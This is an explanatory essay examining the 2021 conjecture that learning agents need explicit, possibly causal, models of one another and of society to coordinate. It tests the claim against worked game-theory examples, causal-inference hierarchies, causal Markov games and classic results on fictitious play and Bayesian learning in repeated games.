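# Whether learning agents need explicit causal models of other agents and of society to coordinate well

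## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies several learning agents in one environment. A learning agent is a system that changes how it acts in response to the results it gets. Most work in the field uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. When two such agents share an environment, each one's reward depends on what the other does. They then face a coordination problem, because they have to choose actions that fit together to avoid outcomes that are bad for both. Drivers at a junction and robots in a warehouse face this problem. The agents' interests may coincide or partly conflict.

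An agent can coordinate with others by using a model of them, meaning anything it uses to predict or explain what they do. Researchers also call these opponent models or agent models, and use "theory of mind" for those that explain behaviour by beliefs, goals or intentions. An independent learner uses no such model. It learns from its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

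In 2021, four computer scientists at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia suggested that agents learning together may need explicit, possibly causal, models of one another and of their society. The suggestion is one sentence in a seven-page paper, and its meaning depends a good deal on the sentences around it.

### The claim of 2021

*Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (Lippi, Mariani and colleagues, 2021) describes a future in which devices and software learn about themselves and their surroundings with little or no built-in knowledge, roughly as infants do. The claim comes in a passage on "autocurricula". In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a designer arranges to direct a learner's progress, often from easy to hard. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) coined "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*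 to mean a sequence of challenges that learners generate for each other. They begin with a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. When there is an opponent, each improvement by one player gives the other a new problem to solve.

By 2021 the method had produced some famous results, including simulated hide-and-seek teams that learned elaborate tactics. Lippi and colleagues wrote that a deep understanding of what drives the process was still missing, and called this a key challenge for the next few years. They claimed that, to gain that understanding, it "may be necessary" to give agents an explicit model "(possibly in causal terms)" of how the other agents and the whole society behave.

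Besides its two hedges, the sentence contains an ambiguity. Its stated goal is understanding, so read literally it is about researchers. To explain how a population of learners develops, they may have to build agents whose models they can inspect. That is a claim about explainability, which the paper elsewhere lists as an open challenge that causal models might help meet. Whether the agents themselves need such models to coordinate is a separate question, and evidence for one reading may not be evidence for the other.

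A later passage supports the reading about coordination. Lippi and colleagues write that general methods for letting agents develop communication and coordination may require agents to have an overall model of their society as well as a model of the world. They call this a "social sense of agency".

### From sense of agency to institutions

The phrase is part of an account of how an agent develops in stages. The agent can observe a set of variables and choose from a set of actions, including doing nothing. First it finds out what its sensors and actuators are. Then it tries actions without a goal and learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. This knowledge of its own actions' effects is its sense of agency, and lets it pursue goals by choosing actions that lead to the state it wants. It also observes changes it did not cause, and so learns to distinguish itself from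 other actors. Strategic thinking starts when the agent includes mental models of those actors in its plans, because it cannot reach some goals without accounting for their actions.

The remaining stages involve the group. Communication adds actions meant to influence others: messages, marks left in the environment, or behaviour conspicuous enough to be noticed. Coordination follows as agents discover what these actions achieve. An agent may learn that it can request the value of a variable it cannot observe, or get another agent to change something it cannot reach itself. Its sense of agency becomes social because it now knows how its actions affect other agents as well as objects such as lamps and doors. In the last stage, institutions, the group settles on norms and incentives that limit who may do what under which conditions. The agents repeat all the stages whenever the environment or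 the population changes.

Lippi and colleagues then add a qualification that bears on their later claim, writing that communication, coordination and institutions "are not strictly necessary" for complex, goal-oriented collective action. If they are right, some groups can act together without communicating, so a model of how communicative acts affect other agents cannot be a general condition of acting together. But the qualification does not mention strategic thinking, so agents may still need models of each other's ordinary behaviour.

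The paper cites Leibo and colleagues for this, which is an odd choice. Their account of two-player competition describes play that keeps improving without messages or norms. But they also discuss fisheries, pastures and other resources that many users share and nobody can fence off. A single fisher who holds back changes too little to save the stock, so individual ingenuity "is not sufficient", and any solution must change the behaviour of a critical fraction of the users. An institution that punishes overfishing can do this. Some groups may well need institutions, then, or something with the same effect, but it would not follow that their members need a *model* of the institution. A fisher can keep to a quota that saves the stock without understanding why it works.

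### What the claim rested on

Lippi and colleagues cite only one work for their claim, *Beyond Autonomy* (Subagdja and Tan, 2019), which they also cite for the role of mental models in strategic thinking. It is a five-page paper written for a conference track for speculative ideas. It concerns artificial companions, which are conversational programs or social robots that people might befriend. Subagdja and Tan argue that self-awareness is "necessary for a companion agent" to engage with people as a real individual would, and they divide the self into identity, embodiment, mind, relationships and memory.

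In this scheme, an agent may represent another agent as being aware of *it*, as a player of hide-and-seek does when he reckons that the seeker cannot see him. Thoughts about what others think, however deeply nested, count as self-awareness only if they refer back to the thinker. In the passage closest to the 2021 claim, Subagdja and Tan suggest that robots on a search-and-rescue mission may have to anticipate what the others think about them, and that a self-driving car might learn the norms of the road from how other drivers behave and what they think of the car. The idea is reasonable, but they offer it as an illustration. The paper reports no experiment of its own and contains no causal model or model of aggregate behaviour. Subagdja and Tan also acknowledge that computing with such nested representations can be intractable.

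The Modena group did run an experiment, but it did not test this claim, because its devices modelled a house rather than one another. In a two-room smart home, the devices tried out their actions, built a causal model of each room, and used the merged models to reach goals that involved both rooms, such as keeping a curtain closed so that one room was lit and the other dark. A follow-up paper, *Individual and Collective Self-Development* (Lippi, Mariani and colleagues, 2022), explains that the agents pooled their observations into one data set and learned a single model from it, which removes most of the difficulty of dealing with another agent. The same paper repeats the claim with both hedges and the same single citation. In a workshop paper that year, Martinelli, Mariani and colleagues were less guarded, writing that intelligent systems *should* become able to develop causal models of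 their social relationships, meaning models of which interactions have which effects on other systems.

The claim therefore began as a conjecture and should not be cited as a finding. This is not a fault, since the paper was meant to list research challenges and is hedged accordingly.

### Two robots in a corridor

Testing the conjecture requires terms from game theory and the study of causation, and one small example can illustrate them all. Two robots, A and B, work at opposite ends of a warehouse and keep meeting at a corridor wide enough for only one. The situation resembles "give-way", a simulated task on which Briglia, Mariani and Zambonelli tried out causal models of the environment, with mixed results, in *A Roadmap Towards Improving Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning With Causal Discovery And Inference* (2025).

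The standard formal setting is a *Markov game*. It consists of a set of states (here, where each robot stands), a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and everyone's actions, and a reward for each agent. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. Suppose that in state s robot A takes action a, and that B chooses action b with probability π(b | s). The chance that A finds itself in state s′ next is then

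P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over B's actions b.

The last factor is the physics of the warehouse, which does not change. But π is B's policy, which changes as B learns. The left-hand side changes with it, and that is all an independent learner in A's position can estimate. Researchers use the term *non-stationarity* for this change in an agent's effective environment caused by other agents' learning. What A learned about the corridor last week may be wrong today, even if the layout is the same.

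To keep the arithmetic short, let each meeting come down to one simultaneous choice, to go or to wait, with these rewards (A's first):

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −6, −6 | 3, 1 |
| **A waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This example has three. In one, A always goes and B always waits; in another, they swap roles. In the third, each robot goes with probability 0.3, independently of the other. Going then earns 3 × 0.7 − 6 × 0.3 = 0.3 on average, and waiting earns 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, so neither robot can do better by changing. This third equilibrium is still poor, because the robots collide in 9 per cent of their meetings and both wait in 49 per cent.

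Suppose a lamp over the corridor picks one of the two robots with equal probability, showing it green and the other red. If both obey, each earns 2 on average. Neither has a reason to disobey, because green means the other will wait and red means the other is coming. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a distribution over joint actions such that no agent, told its own action, gains by choosing another.

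*Regret* measures how much more an agent would have earned with another choice. External regret holds the other agent's moves fixed. Say that A waited at all of 100 meetings and earned 20, while B went at 20 and waited at 80. Against the same moves by B, always going would have earned A 80 × 3 − 20 × 6 = 120, so A's external regret is 100. Policy regret takes into account how the other agent would have reacted. B is a learner, so if A had always gone, B would probably have learned to wait nearly every time, and A's total would have been closer to 300. A can compute external regret from a record of B's moves, but to compute policy regret it has to work out what B would have done if A had acted differently.

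### Association, intervention, counterfactual

That last question is causal. A *causal model* represents what would happen if a variable were set from outside, while a purely predictive model represents only which variables occur together. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning, and the lamp example shows how they differ.

At the level of *association*, A looks at the log of past meetings. B waited every time A went, so a model fitted to this log predicts that going earns 3.

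At the level of *intervention*, A asks what happens if it goes regardless of the lamp, written do(A = go). B obeys the lamp and ignores A, so half the time B also goes. A's expected payoff from going is then ½ × 3 − ½ × 6 = −1.5. If B had instead been watching A and giving way, the log would look the same, but going would still earn 3. A cannot learn which kind of partner it has by logging more rounds under the old routine.

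At the *counterfactual* level, A asks what would have happened in a particular case if it had acted differently. Suppose it ignored the lamp on Tuesday and crashed, and wants to know what waiting would have earned. On average, do(A = wait) earns ½, because B comes through only half the time. But B did come through on Tuesday, so its light was green and waiting would have earned 1. A gets this answer by working out the circumstances from what happened, then changing only its own action.

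When agents learn, it also matters whether A sets a single move or its whole policy for a month, because B may ignore the move but adapt to the policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends Pearl's hierarchy to games and accounts for this difference by also representing how agents' decision rules depend on one another.

Lippi and colleagues match Pearl's levels to their ladder: association to perception, intervention to the sense of agency and the discovery of other actors, and counterfactuals to goal-directed behaviour, strategic thinking and coordination. The last match looks too demanding, because an agent needs only the second level to compare actions by their expected effects. The system that Briglia and colleagues later built works at that level. It scores each action by the expected reward if the agent were made to take it, and removes low-scoring actions before an ordinary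 learning algorithm picks from the rest. Counterfactuals are useful for other tasks, such as deciding which agent's action was responsible for a shared success or failure.

### What a test has to keep apart

The 2021 sentence combines several properties that a model can have or lack separately. A model is *explicit* if it is a separate component that the agent or its designer can query. It is *implicit* if the same information is spread through the policy. A robot that has learned to slow down near the corridor at nine o'clock carries information about B's shifts, but it has no component that a technician could query to find out when B is due. A model may also be causal or merely predictive, and this difference is worth 4.5 points per meeting to a robot that jumps the lamp.

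Models also differ in what they describe. A *model of society* describes aggregate behaviour, such as crowd sizes, prices, norms or conventions, and how it reacts to change. In a warehouse with 400 robots, A may benefit from knowing how long the queue at the corridor gets and how a closure elsewhere would affect it, without knowing anything about any particular robot in the queue. Lippi and colleagues call for explicit, and possibly causal, models of both individuals and society. A finding that a trained network's internal activity reveals its partner's next move would concern an implicit, predictive model of one individual, so it would give very little support to their broader proposal.

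"Need" is also ambiguous. It can mean that coordination is *impossible without* a model, which a single counterexample would refute. If an engineer programs both robots so that the northbound one goes first, they never collide, even though neither has a model of the other. The engineer may have had such a model, but then it is the rule's designer who needs one, rather than the robots. Two independent learners might also find the same rule by trial and error.

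Saying that agents need a model can mean that they do worse without one. Testing this requires a controlled comparison between agents that have the model and otherwise identical agents that lack it. A gain shows that the model helps for the tasks, rival methods and training budgets that the experimenters chose. The nearest thing to an argument in the 2021 paper fits this meaning. It is that reinforcement learning scales badly to complex settings and new domains when it pursues external rewards without building an interpretable model of the world.

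It can also mean that a model is *always present in agents that succeed*, whether or not anyone put it there. A theorem could establish this, and inspecting many successful agents could make it plausible. But the conjecture is about "providing" agents with a model, and designers would not need to provide one if successful agents always had one anyway.

Finally, "coordinating well" usually involves some idea of stability, a word used in three senses, none of which implies another. In one sense, coordination is stable when *play settles*, so that the policies stop changing. Learners' policies may never settle. Leibo and colleagues give the example of games like rock-paper-scissors, in which each adaptation prompts the next and populations can cycle indefinitely. In another sense, coordination is stable when *payoffs stay good*. The robots that each go with probability 0.3 have settled, but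 they average only 0.3 points a meeting. Two robots that keep renegotiating who has priority, but always agree in time for the next meeting, never settle and average 2 points.

In the third sense, agents coordinate well if they still coordinate after a change of partner. Researchers call success with a partner never met in training *zero-shot coordination*. If one pair of robots learns that A goes and B waits, and a second pair learns that C waits and D goes, both pairs are at a Nash equilibrium and neither ever collides. But if new shifts then pair A with D and B with C, A and D crash at their first encounter, while B and C wait at opposite ends of the corridor. Neither pair's training record shows the problem, because each robot had met only one partner.

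## Formal examples: predicting another agent and knowing how it responds

The strongest argument for causal models is that an agent can predict its partner accurately while keeping to its own routine, then go badly wrong when it departs from that routine. The robot that jumped the lamp made this mistake, but an agent can make it even with a sensible plan, an accurate log and a partner that never changes.

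### A shared signal

Two robots, a loader and a carrier, are meant to meet every morning at either the north dock or the south dock. A dispatcher tosses a fair coin to pick the dock and radios the result to both. Each robot hears the message correctly only 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each goes to the dock it hears, so they meet if both hear correctly or both mishear, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. So when the loader is at the north dock, the carrier is there too in 82 per cent of cases. A meeting is worth 1 point and a missed meeting is worth 0. The loader can also skip the meeting and sweep the floor, which is worth 0.6 points. Going to the dock is worth 0.82 points on average while the loader's radio works, so it should go.

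Now the loader's radio breaks. Its log shows that the carrier was at the north dock on 82 per cent of the mornings when the loader was there, so the loader decides to go north every day. But the carrier still follows the dispatcher's coin, and is at the north dock only half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). The loader averages 0.5 points a day, which is less than it would have earned by sweeping.

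As with the lamp, a longer log would not have helped. A carrier without a radio that followed the loader but went to the wrong dock 18 per cent of the time would have produced the same frequencies. With that carrier, going north every day would have earned 0.82.

The loader could have avoided the mistake with very little causal knowledge. The correct figure was also in its log, because the carrier was at the north dock on 50 per cent of *all* mornings. To choose the right percentage, the loader only had to know that the carrier did not react to it. It did not need to know the carrier's goals or beliefs, or even that there was a dispatcher.

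### Games drawn as causal diagrams

The carrier ignores what the loader does, but many partners adjust their policies to what they expect from others. To reason about such partners, researchers draw games as causal diagrams, usually *multi-agent influence diagrams*, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch devised. Circles stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* builds on these diagrams by giving all the arrows a causal meaning.

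Its running example is a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system has data on the worker's education but not their temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. University lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

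Suppose that one worker in five is hard-working. In one Nash equilibrium, all the hard workers and half of the lazy ones go to university, and the firm hires 40 per cent of graduates and nobody else. A third of the graduates are then hard-working, which makes the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. Four questions about university sound much alike but have different answers:

| Question | Worker's average payoff |
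|---|---|
| A worker went to university. How well off are they? | 0.4 × 5 − (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2) = 0.33 |
| Someone picks a worker by lot and sends them to university, and the firm hires as before. How well off are they? | 0.4 × 5 − (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) = 0.2 |
| A worker did not go. How well off would they have been if they had? | 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0 |
| Everyone has to go, and the firm knows it. How well off are they? | 0 − (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2) = −1.8 |

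Workers who choose to study do better than those assigned to study at random because more of them are hard-working and find studying easier. A worker who chose not to study must be lazy, and would have given up 2 in payoff for a 40 per cent chance of a job. If everyone has to study, only a fifth of graduates are hard-working. The firm would lose by hiring them, so it stops hiring, and the workers bear the burden of studying without getting jobs.

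An ordinary payoff table for this game would list each side's plans and the average payoffs they produce. One can get both 0.2 and −1.8 from it, since both come from fixing the worker's plan. But it doesn't show which applies, because that depends on whether the firm hears of the change before it settles its hiring policy. The other two answers depend on temperament, which the table averages over. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) treats timing more generally. Earlier work restricted the order of interventions, and the paper replaces that restriction with a complete set of basic interventions from which one can build any other.

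The diagrams can also show whether an agent needs a model of others at all. Koller and Milch call another agent's decision rule *strategically relevant* to a decision if changing the rule can change which decision is best, and one can check for this by tracing paths through the diagram. In the job market, the workers' rule is relevant to the firm because what a degree reveals depends on who goes to university. If the firm's hiring system could see temperament, the workers' rule would no longer be relevant. The firm would hire hard workers and reject lazy ones whatever rule the workers followed, so it would not need a model of their behaviour.

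The worker needs to know the firm's hiring rule but not the firm's payoffs. The payoffs become useful when the rule is about to change, because the worker can use them to work out the new one. So explaining a partner's behaviour by its goals, rather than only predicting it, is worthwhile when that behaviour may change.

An analyst can reach these conclusions by knowing the payoffs and assuming how the agents choose their policies. Even then, the game may have several equilibria that give different answers. In another equilibrium of the same job market, nobody goes to university and the firm hires nobody. A learner playing such a game knows much less than the analyst, but may still do well by copying whatever has worked.

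### Causal Markov Games

Maiti and Bareinboim (2026), in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, make the bolder claim that agents who consider only the effects of their actions can settle on equilibria far worse than those achievable by agents who also reason counterfactually. Their main example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the police repeatedly arrest two friends and question them separately. Each time, each friend either stays silent or betrays the other. The payoffs also depend on hidden circumstances, such as the strength of the evidence or the disposition of the judge. The friends cannot observe these circumstances, but their intuitions about what to do are influenced by them.

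The friends may live in either of two environments. In one, their intuitions always read the circumstances correctly, and in the other they always misread them. The average payoff per arrest, to each friend, is:

| Both friends | Intuitions correct | Intuitions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| follow their intuition | 0 | −2.4 |
| do the opposite | −2.4 | 0 |
| always betray (the Nash equilibrium) | −1.9 | −1.9 |
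| copy the other's last move (tit-for-tat) | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Friends cannot learn which environment they are in by experimenting with actions alone, because the two environments differ only in how the circumstances are linked to the action, and a friend who acts by a fixed rule or a coin toss cuts that link. Friends who notice their intuition, and find out whether to follow it or defy it, can get 0 in both environments. A friend who trusts a misleading intuition against a partner who always betrays loses 8.9 per arrest, while the partner loses nothing.

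Maiti and Bareinboim prove that one can construct such a pair of environments for any Markov game in which some agent has at least two actions. Following intuition earns less reward than the Nash equilibrium in one environment and more in the other. The proof in effect adds a hidden coin to the game. Suppose the agent's intuition is to take action a on heads and action b on tails. One environment adds a bonus of 2κ for taking a on heads and a penalty of 2κ for taking it on tails. For an agent that ignores the coin, these cancel out on average. An agent that follows its intuition gets the bonus half the time and never the penalty, so it gains an average of κ per step. Swapping the bonus and the penalty makes it lose κ instead. Since κ can be any number, the gap can be as large as one likes.

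The theorem therefore shows what is possible in any game, but does not establish how often real games include such a coin. In the proof, only the agent with the coin gains or loses, and every other agent keeps its equilibrium payoff.

More importantly for the 2021 conjecture, the gain comes mainly from an agent's use of its own intuition, and little of it comes from a causal model of its partner. Maiti and Bareinboim's method adds the intuitions to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary Markov game. It then solves each stage as a *Bayesian game*, in which each player has some private information (here, its own intuition). An agent with no causal model could get the same benefit by treating its intuition as one more observation and learning by trial and error whether to follow it. The framework also excludes the situation of the loader and the carrier, because it assumes that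 the hidden influences on different agents are independent, so that, in a given state, one agent's intuition carries no information about another's.

The method also needs a lot of data. Even if the learner sees everyone's intuitions after each step, the guarantee requires more episodes than the one for ordinary Markov games, by a factor of the number of joint actions squared. Two agents with two actions each have four joint actions, so the factor is 16. With five actions each, it is 625, although Maiti and Bareinboim think a sharper analysis could reduce it. They have another algorithm for two players who never see each other's intuitions. It infers how the opponent's hidden intuition matters from the pattern of rewards and state changes, so it does build a model of the other agent. But its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data, and both players must cooperate by acting at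 random while they explore.

They tried this second algorithm on the prisoner's dilemma, in the environment where intuitions are correct. After 100,000 rounds of random exploration, the learner played 10,000 rounds each against tit-for-tat and constant betrayal, neither of which learns. The learner's score stayed near zero, while its opponents lost about 35,000 and 23,000 points, respectively. These are roughly the totals we would expect if the learner had simply followed its intuition.

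Their other experiment used simulated agents and movable targets. Gusts of wind moved the targets and blinded the agents' sensors. During gusts, the program used the true state of the simulation to compute the move that would take each "counterfactual" agent towards its target, and gave the agent that move as an extra input. These agents beat agents without the input by 7.9 points each in a cooperative task (−24.0 against −31.9) and by 21.0 in a task with an adversary. This advantage is to be expected, since they knew where to go while the other agents could see nothing.

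Even in episodes without wind, where the extra input stayed blank throughout, the cooperative agents trained with it were 7.1 points ahead of those trained without it, which is most of the average gap. The difference in those episodes must come from the policies learned in training, and it could be chance, since each condition had only one training run. In an earlier trial with a different learning algorithm, the adversary learned to exploit the better-informed agents, which ended up behind the agents without the input.

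### The reply that acting is intervening

The loader went wrong because it relied on records from mornings when it could hear the dispatcher. It could also have tried going north for 20 mornings. It would have met the carrier about 10 times, rather than the 16 it expected from its log, and scored about 2 points less than by sweeping. The obvious reply to the argument for causal models is that a learner that tries things out is already intervening, so it can learn what its actions do without representing why.

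*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the reply a formal basis. Rewards come after actions, so a correlation between the two misleads only if a *confounder* exists, meaning a common cause of both that the learner does not observe. An agent that learns from its own experience knows what its choices depend on, so nothing hidden can influence both its choices and its rewards. The frequencies in its data therefore equal the effects of its actions.

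They rely on the condition that the policy that produced the data and the policy the agent is learning use the same observations. In one of their examples, a hockey player's health affects both whether he shoots and whether he scores. The player knows how he feels, so he can learn from experience when to shoot, but a coach who does not know how the player feels may misjudge the effect of shooting.

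The loader violates this condition when its radio fails. Its log was recorded while it could hear the dispatcher, but its new policy has to work without that information, so it is in effect learning from the records of a better-informed robot. The condition also explains the example of the two friends. A friend who ignores intuition estimates the average effect of each action correctly but leaves out a useful observation. Once the friend includes it, ordinary trial and error works again.

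Schulte and Poupart make an exception for *hindsight*, which covers counterfactual questions like the one about Tuesday's crash in the corridor. For example, suppose the loader goes north one morning and the carrier that follows it turns up at the south dock. Whether they would have met if the loader had gone south depends on what is wrong with the carrier. If it sometimes goes to the opposite dock from the loader, it would have gone north, and they would still have missed each other. If it sometimes ignores the loader and tosses a coin, it would have been at the south dock anyway, and they would have met.

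One carrier goes to the opposite dock from the loader 18 per cent of the time, and another chooses its dock by coin toss 36 per cent of the time. Both meet the loader on 82 per cent of mornings, whichever dock the loader chooses. The loader therefore cannot tell them apart by varying its own movements, but it does not need to tell them apart to choose a dock for tomorrow.

### Where trial and error falls short

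The reply can fail for the many agents that learn from records of what others did. Schulte and Poupart conclude that records mislead when the learner cannot act for itself, wants a different policy from the one that produced the data, and cannot see something that influenced the original choices. In their example, a car learns from human drivers who were watching the tail light of the car in front, but its data contain only speeds and positions. Records are safe if the learner can see everything that influenced the choices. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, first trained on games between masters, and it could see everything on the board that they saw. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats learning by acting, learning from another policy's data and inferring effects from observation as separate tasks, because they differ in how the learner interacts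 with its environment and what it has to assume.

Experience also becomes outdated, especially when partners adapt. Schulte and Poupart analyse a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, where past trials are a good guide to future results, but they may not be in the job market. A government that tested compulsory university on a few randomly chosen workers would find no harm, since these workers would average 0.2 points, the same as workers in general. If it then made everyone go, the average would drop to −1.8, because the firm would stop hiring graduates. By trial and error, the government could discover this only by sending everyone and waiting for the firm to react, whereas a model of the firm's payoffs would let it predict the drop beforehand. An agent that copes well with many such changes may have to learn a causal model even if nobody supplies one, a possibility that the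 theorems on causal world models address.

Some actions are too risky to try even once. The loader lost 2 points while learning, but a self-driving car cannot find out by experiment whether oncoming drivers will swerve.

### The case for "causality first"

*Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius, 2021), published in the same year as Lippi and colleagues' work, had already argued for a "causality first" perspective on multi-agent learning, mostly on the basis of these limits. Grimbly and colleagues knew of no research that explicitly combined graphical causal models with multi-agent learning, but they listed some that used counterfactuals, including work that rewards agents for influencing one another.

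They accepted that a learner that acts is intervening, and looked elsewhere for the benefits of causal models. Such models could help combine data collected under different policies, judge whether a policy learned in one set of conditions will work in another, and answer "what if?" questions where experiments are expensive, dangerous or impossible. Grimbly and colleagues expected learning from recorded data to be harder with several agents, because the other agents' hidden policies also affect the data.

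Grimbly and colleagues offered less on non-stationarity. An agent that knows another agent is nearby can attribute some of the noise in its observations to that agent's unknown policy, but this alone does not let it predict what the other agent will do next. Their worked example is a network of four road junctions, where a separate agent controls the lights at each junction. Each agent observes traffic only on the adjacent roads and has a causal model of its own part of the network, and neighbours' models share some variables. The scheme makes explicit which agents share which information, but they did not test whether it would reduce traffic.

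Others have since taken up the programme. Meyer-Vitali (2025), in *Multi-Agent Causal Reinforcement Learning*, asserts that agents coordinate better when they share causal models, but supports this with a diagram of travel and energy use in a city rather than an experiment. In his doctoral research at Modena, *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Briglia (2026) had each agent learn a causal model from its own data and use it for the action filtering described earlier. This made learning safer and more efficient in semi-cooperative tasks, but the gains shrank in strongly cooperative ones, where one would most expect a model of others to help.

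Briglia's explanation is that each agent's model left out how the agents influence one another. This is plausible, but he leaves richer multi-agent models to future work, so the results do not show that including those influences would restore the gains. He also considers it an open question when causal reasoning becomes necessary in multi-agent learning.

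## Theorems about learning in repeated games, with and without models of others

Research on *repeated games*, which game theorists have studied since the 1950s, partly answers Briglia's open question about when causal reasoning becomes necessary. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation over and over, as the robots do in the corridor. A theorem about such games specifies what the players know, how they choose their actions and what outcome results. If players with no model of each other provably reach some goal, a model isn't necessary for reaching it.

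### Counting the other player's moves

The simplest way of learning with a model of others is *fictitious play*. Each player counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of the next move, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) describes a version in which players also start with a weight on each of the other's actions, as if they had already seen a few rounds. They forecast like a Bayesian who is sure that the other player draws every move from one fixed but unknown distribution. This model is explicit and predictive, but it assumes that the other player doesn't react.

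The model is crude but often works. Once the players reach an equilibrium in which each would lose by switching, they stay there. Their frequencies of play also converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and in two-player games with two actions per player if the players use a suitable rule for breaking ties. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a two-player game with three actions per player in which the frequencies never converge.

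But the frequencies can converge without any coordination. Suppose two robots share two charging points, A and B. Each earns 1 if they choose different points and 0 otherwise. Both start with a weight of 1 on A and √2 (about 1.41) on B.

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Both robots choose | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.41 | A | 0 |
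| 4 | 3 | 2.41 | B | 0 |

In round 1, each robot expects the other to go to B, so both go to A. Each then thinks the other is more likely to go to A, so both go to B, and they keep switching together in this way. After 1,000 rounds, each robot estimates a 49.98 per cent chance that the other will go to A. The true frequency is 50 per cent, and choosing A and B with equal probability is also a Nash equilibrium of this game. The robots have learned each other's frequencies almost exactly but earned no points. If they had chosen by tossing coins, they would have earned about 500 points each.

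Fudenberg and Kreps devised the example. Their 1992 version has slightly different payoffs, but its players also earn zero in every round. Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that real players would overlook such a striking pattern. *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* uses the example to argue that converging beliefs are the wrong test of success when players need to coordinate.

If both robots forecast well enough to notice the alternation, they would still meet, because each would expect the other at A next and go to B. Two robots with the same history and the same deterministic rule always make the same choice, however good their forecasts are, so they need randomness or some difference between them to choose differently.

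Updating in turn, as players do in the original version of fictitious play, which Berger (2006) revived, is enough for the two robots to coordinate. The second robot sees the first go to A before choosing, and so goes to B.

In *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996), agents share the same payoffs and break ties at random. If the charging robots did this and started with equal weights, they would choose at random in the first round. Half the time they would choose different points, and each would then have reason to keep repeating its choice. Otherwise both would switch in the next round, which would make their weights equal again and lead to another random choice. The chance of still being uncoordinated after ten such random rounds is less than 1 in 1,000. Boutilier points out that each agent's model is wrong, because it treats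 the other agent as fixed when that agent is also learning. The agents still converge because of how best responses work in such games.

The assumption that the other player does not react can also cost a player money. Fudenberg and Kreps illustrate this with the following game, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

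Row 2 always earns the row player one point more than row 1, whatever the column player does. If she takes his behaviour as given, she plays row 2, he learns to answer with column 1, and she earns 2. If she plays row 1 every time, he learns to answer with column 2, and she earns 3. Always playing row 1 looks like a mistake when measured by external regret, since row 2 would have earned 4 against the same moves. But he made those moves only because she kept playing row 1. She can see the advantage of doing so only if she has a causal model of how he learns, or if she tries row 1 for long enough to find out.

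The two players settle at row 2 and column 1 without such a model. The model would earn one of them 1 more point a round, but it is not necessary for stability here. Fudenberg and Kreps defend the assumption of no reaction mainly for large populations, where one player's move hardly affects what future partners do. They find it hard to justify for a small group, because each player would have to believe that the others, unlike itself, are not learning.

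### Bayesian learners and the grain of truth

A more sophisticated player could allow for its partner's reactions by forming hypotheses about the partner's whole policy, such as "cooperates until I defect, then defects forever". It gives each hypothesis a probability, updates the probabilities after every round, and chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff. Each hypothesis is a small causal model because it specifies how the partner would respond to moves the player has not made.

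Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players converge towards equilibrium play if each gives some probability, however small, to the policies the others are really using (the *grain of truth* condition). Eventually no player can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its plan. The theorem also requires every player to know the game and to be a Bayesian of this kind.

The condition is hard to meet when everyone is learning. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show why with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other defects, and then defect for ever. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is another policy of the same type, so each player's beliefs cover what the other will do. The players end up either cooperating for ever or defecting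 for ever. If tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, is added to the list, the best reply to the expanded list is not on it, so a player that follows this reply does something its equally capable partner has ruled out.

Adding the missing policy to the list does not solve the problem, because the best reply changes again. Nachbar (1997) showed that the same difficulty arises in many games, where beliefs broad enough to cover a natural range of policies lead to best replies outside that range. Foster and Young (2001) found games in which rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a forecast, the other player sees the action and may change its behaviour, which makes the forecast wrong. Designers can avoid the problem by having agents infer which of a few listed types a partner belongs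 to, but the partner's type may not be on the list.

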